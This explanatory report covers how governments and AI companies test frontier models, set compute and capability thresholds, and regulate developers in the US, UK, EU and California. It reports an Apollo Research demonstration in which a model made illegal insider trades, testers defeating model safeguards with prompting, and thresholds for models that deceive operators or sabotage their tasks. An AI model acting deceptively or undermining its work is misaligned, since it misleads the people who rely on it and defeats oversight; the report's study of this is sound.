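# How governments evaluate the capabilities of frontier AI models, and how they keep the evaluations current

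## What a government capability evaluation regime is

A government capability evaluation regime is the set of arrangements a state uses to find out what the most advanced AI models can do and to impose reviews or duties based on the results. The first date from late 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each founded an institute to test AI models. The European Union and California have since passed laws, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a classified test of models' hacking ability. Much of the concern is about abilities that are equally useful for good and bad ends. A model that helps a chemist or a security engineer may also help someone planning an attack, and a company may release it before anyone outside the company knows it can do so.

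Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can fall behind the frontier without changing, so governments have needed a firmer definition to write into rules. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the term "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons (Federal Register, 2023). The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) used a broader category, "advanced AI systems", which also included narrow models if they could cause harm in a particular field.

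### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not the company lets customers use it that way. For example, evaluators might test how well a model finds flaws in software, a skill useful both for repairing programs and for breaking into them. They could give the model good tools and several attempts at a set of programs with known flaws, then count how many flaws it finds.

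Suppose the model refuses a user's request to look for flaws in a bank's software. The refusal is a safeguard, a term that also covers the filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model. The model is as capable as before, so evaluators who scored its refusals as failures would underrate it. The 2023 order's definition expressly included models whose developers had supplied them with safeguards against the dangerous use. American testers work on the same principle. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

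Testers evaluate safeguards separately, by trying to get round them. When the AI Safety Institute did this in 2023 with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting defeated a model's safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Developers have had three years to improve on those results, but the results still show why a government would want to know a model's underlying capabilities, since users get access to them if a safeguard fails after release.

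In a third version of the example, the model searches for flaws unasked, perhaps during a routine job on a company's network. Here the question is what the model tends to do. Testers study this by placing a model in a situation and watching what it chooses. In one demonstration for the AI Safety Institute, Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, set up a language model as a stock trader for a fictional company. The researchers told it that insider trading was illegal, pressured it about the company's finances and then gave it an insider tip. It bought the stock 70% of the time, though nobody had told it to break the law. A test of trading skill would have missed this behaviour. The institute cautioned that a single staged example does not show how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

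Official work does not always separate these properties. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) grouped "abilities and tendencies" together when it listed what could let a model escape human control, such as deceiving the people running it. DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, measures both capability and safeguards. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test and found that they were generally 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%, which is a measure of capability. Scale also found that models which recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases, which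 is a measure of safeguards. A developer could train its model to refuse such questions more often without reducing its knowledge of chemistry.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and open weights

DualChem is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule applied the same way to every model. Because the tasks stay the same, evaluators can compare models and track progress over time. The AI Safety Institute asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

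Red-teaming is open-ended probing by experts who try to bring out dangerous abilities or defeat safeguards. The institute first ran automated question sets, which it described as potentially "broad but shallow", and used the results to decide where experts should probe. The 2023 order used the term more broadly, applying "AI red-teaming" to any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including discriminatory outputs. A "red-team result" in a government document may therefore concern a capability, a safeguard or a tendency.

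How much each kind of test matters depends partly on how a developer releases its model. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, uses the term "widely available model weights" in its report on the subject. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it released in August 2026. A government can test such a model without asking permission. But users can remove the safeguards from their own copies, and the developer cannot recall those copies, so testing an open-weight model's capabilities matters far more than testing its safeguards. A British minister told Parliament in February 2025 that the UK institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

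### The six parts of a regime

A test result has no effect unless someone is required, or at least willing, to act on it. Tests are therefore only one of the six parts of a working regime.

The coverage rule decides which models or developers the regime applies to. The 2023 American order set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Companies had to report on any model above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if they had trained it mainly on biological sequence data. The UK institute has not used a fixed threshold. It wrote in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to test every model and chose among them by estimated risk, using training compute and expected accessibility as rough guides.

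Either the government or the developer may run the tests, and news coverage easily confuses the two. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, from spring 2026, carries a correction noting that the Biden order required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests and did not have the government run independent ones.

Access determines which version of a model the testers get and when they get it. They may get the product that customers use or a version without safeguards, and they may get it months before release or on release day. The review window is the period before release when a government has access to the model.

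Someone must then decide what the results mean. The decision-maker may be a regulator, an intelligence agency or the company itself, and its decision should carry some consequence, such as a delay, a duty to add protections or early access for defenders. Britain's regime deliberately provides for almost no such decisions or consequences. The AI Safety Institute stated that it was not a regulator, did not aim to designate any system as "safe" and bore no responsibility for release decisions. The American order of 2023 was stricter in that it made reporting compulsory, but its reporting rules did not provide for a bad result to delay a release.

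The last part is a revision procedure, which sets who may change the tests and thresholds and how often. The 2023 order, for example, instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The 10²⁶ figure was to apply only until the Secretary defined those conditions.

### How the institutions developed

The British and American institutes appeared within days of each other. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. That same week, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) announced an institute within NIST to support the work the order had assigned to the department. The British institute opened on 2 November, at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (UK government) presented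 it as a permanent home for the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had been working for some months. By its third progress report, the British institute had begun testing models before their release.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed its focus. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, introduced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, maintained that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to accept for its work on bias, which no longer fitted the remit. A year earlier, the institute had published an experiment in which a language model gave career advice to a teenager interested in French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when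 told that the teenager's parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when told they were less affluent.

The European Union chose legislation. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with those duties. California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.

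American federal policy moved in the opposite direction for a time. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Order 14110, ending the reporting duty (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The institute remained, as did its voluntary 2024 agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The announcement, U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), criticised "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and gave the centre the new task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But CAISI kept a testing role, and the same document put it in charge of unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical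 weapons as the priorities.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model has unusual hacking ability. The newsletter binarybreakaway (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* that Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public as too great a threat to cybersecurity. CIO Dive judged that the model's debut forced the administration to consider a new role for government in evaluating AI. On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

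The change was sharper for the White House than for the testers. CAISI disclosed in the same announcement that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and Axios noted that testing had continued after the 2025 upheaval. Presidential interest returned in the spring of 2026. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked.

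By late October the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which NIST now uses in its notices. The company agreements and most of the published evaluations date from its time as CAISI and use that name.

The four regimes that came out of this history differ most in who runs the tests and what happens afterwards. The American federal column below follows the text of Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The detailed framework under that order was complete in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

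| | US (Order 14409) | UK (AISI) | EU (AI Act) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Advanced models that the institute selects by estimated risk | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for the largest companies |
| Tests | Classified government benchmarking of cyber capabilities | Government question sets, red-teaming, uplift studies and agent tests | Developers' own evaluations, including adversarial testing | Developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk |
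| Access to the model | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary, before and after release | On demand by the AI Office | None for the state, which relies on reports |
| Decision-maker | Director of the National Security Agency | Developers, for release decisions | European Commission, through the AI Office | Developers, with enforcement by the Attorney General |
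| Consequence | Early access for government and chosen partners, with no licensing | Feedback to developers and advice to government | Duties to assess and reduce risk, with fines | Duties to publish and to report incidents, with civil penalties |
| Procedure for revision | Upkeep of the benchmark by federal agencies | The institute's own discretion | Amendment of thresholds by the Commission | Yearly recommendations to the legislature from 2027 |

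## Which models fall under the rules

Lawmakers have four main ways to decide which models a regime covers. They can set a threshold for training compute, developer size or measured capability, or they can let an official list models individually. Several laws combine these methods. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the choice of companies as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

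### The figures in the law

The EU's AI Act formally classifies general-purpose models by capability. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, a model carries "systemic risk" if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model should not be classified as carrying systemic risk.

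The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria it must consider. These are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute (or a stand-in such as cost or energy use), the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results and its reach. A model is presumed to have a large reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

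California's SB 53, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good results). A company that trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. So a start-up with no revenue that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have the lighter duties, and a bank that bought access to the start-up's model would have none.

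New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that passed the 10²⁶ threshold and cost at least $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). JD Supra reports that it also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The original law also defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute, and exempted universities doing academic research, according to JD Supra.

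New York's amended RAISE Act instead adopts California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). It does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

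South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶. The American federal order uses measured capability, with a classified threshold for hacking ability. A Michigan bill would use spending, covering any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

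### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run from N, the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word), and D, the number of tokens in the run.

When the model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the network to find out how the model's error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate value. These two calculations each cost about as much as the forward pass, so together they add four operations per parameter. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

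C ≈ 6ND

Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and a training run of 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. To reach 10²⁶ operations with the same model, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens or use the remaining 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning afterwards.

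N counts only active parameters because many models use a fraction of their parameters for any one token. A model with a trillion parameters that used 40 billion at a time would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of compute, such as that used to relate the tokens in a long text to one another. It also fits pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a large body of text, better than reinforcement learning, where the model uses further compute to generate practice answers.

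### The case for a compute line

The argument for compute thresholds is that developers know the figure before training ends, officials can check it easily, and it tracks capability. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds on broadly these grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They saw a threshold as a first filter for picking out models that deserve closer study, and did not treat compute as a measure of risk.

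Developers can estimate a model's training compute well before training starts, because they choose the model's size and the amount of data in advance and can put both into the formula. A compute rule can therefore apply during training, before there is a finished model to test. California's statute directs the officials who review its definitions to aim for ones that developers can apply before training or deployment. Compute is harder to predict when training continues after release, and a developer that keeps improving an existing model may pass the threshold months later without having planned to.

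Anyone with the developer's records of chips and running time can easily check how much compute a model's training used. Outsiders have to estimate it, and recent estimates have been poor. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, saying it was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Within a week Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than a tenth of that amount. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that people often overestimate the company's training compute, as reported in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A regulator that wants to enforce a compute threshold therefore needs access to the developer's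 records or has to trust the developer's own count.

The rules depend mainly on the premise that compute tracks capability. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute was a weak predictor, that its relationship to risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that smaller models kept overtaking larger ones.

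Better training methods have steadily reduced the compute needed for a given result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates, which imply that this requirement halves every six to eight months. The 10²⁶ figure dates from President Biden's order of October 2023. If the requirement kept halving at that rate until December 2026, a developer could now use between 1.4 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to match what took 10²⁶ in 2023, which is below even the European threshold. The estimates are rough and the pace may have varied, but it would have to be far slower for a fixed figure to remain a stable marker of capability.

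Reinforcement learning has weakened the link further. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories set themselves common limits based partly on loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The laboratories measure loss on different data, and the scores come from different test set-ups, so the comparison between the Claude models is more reliable. Loss also differs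 from compute, and both the Californian and the European compute counts include reinforcement learning. Still, the figures show that a model can improve a good deal without better pretraining.

In the same post, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, citing a clarification on social media. Kaplan's statement is the strongest evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold, because it means that a model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

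The consequences for Anthropic depend on the rest of its models. "Most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum post, thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. One model above that threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the law requires a report on release only for models above the threshold, so a Claude model below it would not need one. New York copied the definition, so its rules will have the same gap from January.

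Europe's lower threshold probably still covers many of these models, though Kaplan did not say how many operations each one used. The disclosure also weakens Sacks's arithmetic. If a leading model used just under 10²⁶ operations, it would exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ by a factor of less than ten. Sacks's other objection, that such a threshold could burden small developers and favour richer rivals, does not depend on the arithmetic. A lower threshold does cover more companies, which is one reason to combine it with a test of company size.

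Compute is still useful as a filter that developers can apply early, if the threshold is low enough and other rules can catch the models it misses, but it no longer works as a definition of the frontier. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on California's AI policy before SB 53 passed, supported thresholds because they help keep policy narrow. It also warned that numerical thresholds were particularly likely to become obsolete.

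### Size, capability and listing

A revenue threshold is easy to apply, since companies already keep accounts, and it spares small firms the cost of compliance, which SB 53's preamble gives as one of its aims. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up may spend a billion dollars of investors' money on a model before it earns anything. And because California counts revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company can have large revenues for months before the heavier duties begin. The legislature acknowledged in the preamble that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Michigan's spending test would cover the start-up, but it too would miss a developer that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

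Measured capability comes closest to what governments want to know. But a developer has to build the model and give testers access before anyone can tell whether the rule applies, so it cannot be sure of its legal position when it plans a training run. The result also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities.

Officials who decide which models to list can consider all this evidence at once, including facts that no legislator foresaw. For this reason, Recital 111 presents the Commission's power to designate models as a complement to the compute threshold. But officials can list only models they know about, and developers find it harder to predict an official's judgement than to tell whether a model meets a numerical threshold. A listing power works best alongside a duty to notify, so that officials learn of models they might list.

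### Four hard cases

A small model distilled from a large one can fall well below both compute thresholds. By the formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fourteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the Californian one. Recital 111 also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but this closes little of the gap. If the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generated a trillion tokens of training text for the small model, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add 8 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁴.

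The developer's size would not bring the distilled model under California's law either, because revenue matters only if the company has already trained a frontier model, and most of the duties concern frontier models. New York's original $5 million clause was meant to cover this case, but lawmakers dropped it to match California. Michigan's bill could cover the developer if it spent enough. Otherwise, only a capability test or a designation by the Commission would bring the distilled model under the rules.

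The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as its new provider. The rule of thumb is that this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose that a small group downloads an open-weight model that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and tunes it on a billion tokens of hacking examples. The tuning takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5,000 times what the group used.

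California counts the compute used to train the original model as part of a modified model's total, so a modified copy of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is still a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. On the natural reading, a group that only tuned the model does not qualify. Its revenue would also be too small to trigger a rule based on company size. A capability test could show that the modified copy is dangerous, and an official could list it as covered, but neither step would do much if the copy were already circulating and its makers were anonymous. Regulators would have to focus on the original developer before it released the weights.

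The third case is a model that gets much more computing time when it answers. Users can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best result. A thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each by the 400-billion-parameter model would use about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of its training compute. None of this counts towards a training threshold or changes the developer's size. A capability rule can capture the extra ability, but only up to the computing budget the testers chose. The same model may fall below a capability threshold on a small budget and exceed it on a large one. A capability rule therefore needs to specify a budget, and officials with a listing power need a way to reopen a case when users start using more computing time.

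The last case is a model that its developer uses only internally. It may write code on the company's own systems or help build its successor, and thieves could steal its weights. The most capable model in existence may be an internal one. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

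Compute and size rules can cover internal models in principle, because neither depends on release, but many duties apply only once a model is released. SB 53 requires a public report when a company deploys a frontier model, and it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. It partly covers internal models by requiring large frontier developers to assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This duty applies only to frontier models, so it does not apply to an internal model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however capable the model is. New York's law applies only to developers that make their models available in the state.

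The European position on internal models is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Annex XIII*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and the two-week notice can be due before training ends. A developer could argue that a model it uses every day to write its own software is still in development, and the Commission could answer that routine use goes beyond development. The Commission's power to designate models does not settle the question, because it can only designate models that meet the definition. Capability rules have a more practical problem with internal models, because government testers need the developer to tell them that the model exists and give them access to it.

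A report California published in November 2026 proposes changing what its law covers. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted both proposals without keeping the 10²⁶ threshold, developers would have to submit internal models to independent testing before deciding whether to release them.

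## How capability levels and thresholds are set

A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a regime puts a model in a stricter class. The people who set that level usually start from a risk that no test can measure directly, such as a model helping to attack a power grid.

### From a worry to a cut-off

The first step is to write a threat scenario that names the attacker, the target and the harm, such as "a small criminal group with no specialist knowledge cuts off a city's power for several days". A broad description like "AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure" is too vague, because the skills an attack requires depend on who is attacking and what they want to achieve.

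Experts then list what the group would have to do. It would need to break into the utility's office network, move from there to the network that controls the equipment, and understand the control system well enough to open the circuit breakers. To keep the power off for days, it would also have to stop engineers from closing them again.

Next, testers look for a measurable sign of each ability. For the break-in, this might be the share of simulated office networks that the model breaks into. For the control system, it might be whether the model can operate a replica it has not seen before. Finally, someone picks a cut-off, such as success on 50% of the tasks.

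The last step, setting the cut-off, depends most on judgement. An attacker who can try a hundred utilities and does not care which one fails needs a far lower success rate than one who wants to black out a particular city. The right cut-off therefore depends on the scenario, and one reasonable expert could set it at 20% and another at 60%.

Developers also differ on how to combine the abilities. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Meta sets its high-risk threshold by whether a model provides all the "enabling capabilities" that a threat scenario requires. A model with three of the four abilities in the grid example would stay below such a threshold, even if criminals could easily hire someone with the fourth. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead bases its threshold on whether a model can replace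 the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. One ability may be enough to cross that threshold, if the company has identified the barrier correctly.

### Absolute, relative and added-help thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of ability. A relative threshold is based on how a model compares with the best existing one. An added-help threshold is based on what the model lets people do beyond what they could do with existing tools.

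The choice can change a model's class. Suppose a regime has three classes (standard, elevated and high) and a new model completes 55% of a set of grid-attack tasks. The best existing model completes 60%, but its developer offers it only to a few vetted companies. Untrained people complete 40% of the tasks with tools anyone can get, and 55% with the new model.

| Kind of threshold | Cut-offs | The new model's result | Class |
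|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Elevated from 30%, high from 50% | 55% | High |
| Added help | Elevated from 10 points above public tools, high from 30 points | 15 points above | Elevated |
| Relative | Elevated if level with the best model, high from 10 points above it | 5 points below | Standard |

The advantage of absolute thresholds is that their meaning stays the same. If a score of 50% was dangerous last year, it is still dangerous now. But once anyone can download a model that scores 60%, imposing strict duties on the next model that scores 55% does little to protect the grid.

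Relative thresholds direct attention to the newest abilities, which testers understand least, but they can miss gradual progress. If each new model beats the last by 8 points, five releases can raise the best score from 20% to 60% without any model entering the high class. A developer that stays slightly behind the leader would also remain in the standard class, even if its safeguards were much weaker.

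Added help is the measure closest to what a government wants to know before a release, which is how much difference the release would make. But this measure can also drift, because each released model becomes one of the existing tools that testers compare the next model against. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons avoids this by always comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, an added-help threshold works much like an absolute one.

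All three kinds also require deciding how much harm counts, and official and company documents differ on this by orders of magnitude. The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act*, a US House bill on frontier developers, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A blackout that killed 500 people would therefore exceed the bill's threshold for deaths but fall short of OpenAI's. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

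Britain has not settled the question either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

### The companies' levels

Companies wrote the first detailed capability levels. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now uses the companies' frameworks as a source and point of reference.

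Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns novel weapons and assumes attackers with millions of dollars and staff who hold recent doctorates from leading programmes. A model reaches this threshold if such attackers could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

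A further threshold covers models that could sabotage the work they are given. It depends partly on the model's ability to act independently and deceptively, and also on how much people rely on it and which systems it can access. A model could therefore cross this threshold without further training if a company gave it access to more sensitive systems.

The last threshold concerns AI that automates research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the work, over at least three generations of models. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms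 in a year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, they would make two years' gains in one year, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Even careful definitions can be ambiguous. The February 2026 version of the policy set this threshold at compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean faster growth in AI capabilities or higher researcher productivity, which can double without doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant capabilities.

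OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open up new ones. For example, a model that automated complete cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets would be High. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a third-party summary of the third version of the company's framework, they cover misuse, the acceleration of AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The misuse levels include weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

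The three companies worry about much the same things, but a government could not easily merge their levels into one scale. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their thresholds in different terms, and neither attaches a test score to most of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Since February 2026 it has instead called for developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, which leaves more to judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new policy and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Anthropic's uncertainty about the tests seems genuine, but outsiders can learn from the policy what the company fears and still not know which test results would show that a model had crossed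 a threshold.

### Official tiers and hazard levels

The European Union lets developers write their own capability levels but regulates the form of those levels. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers that sign it to define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so that the developer describes the next danger in advance. A developer may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.

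METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies that draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter (METR, 2025). In one version, METR describes the cyber risk as enabling attacks so sophisticated that they normally require well-resourced human experts. A developer would still have to decide which attacks count and how reliably the model must carry them out, so two companies could follow the template and set very different thresholds.

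*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short, unsigned American proposal from November 2026, would have the government set the levels. It objects that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that a handful of developers write their own standards. It calls on NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to draw up a single scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, whereas the threshold in the current federal order is classified.

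The proposal is modeled on two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by comparing the amount of each radioactive material on site with a published threshold quantity. Biosafety levels match a laboratory's precautions to the pathogens it handles, based on factors such as how a disease spreads and whether a treatment exists. In both systems, the level determines the required protections, so operators know what to build before an inspection.

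The comparison is weaker on measurement. Inspectors weighing plutonium will get the same answer whatever technique they use, but a model's measured ability may jump when someone finds a better way to prompt it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology raised a related objection to OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal regulation, pointing out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating cyber, weapons or loss-of-control capabilities. The plan does not say how many levels there should be or where the lines should fall, so the agencies would have to settle both, and probably the methods too, within the six months. Testing the scale against real incidents would help most for cyberattacks, which are common, and much less for biological weapons, where a government cannot wait for cases to learn from.

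China is also working on grading AI safety risks. In September, the country's cybersecurity standards body, National Technical Committee 260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes an appendix of grading principles.

### A score near the cut-off

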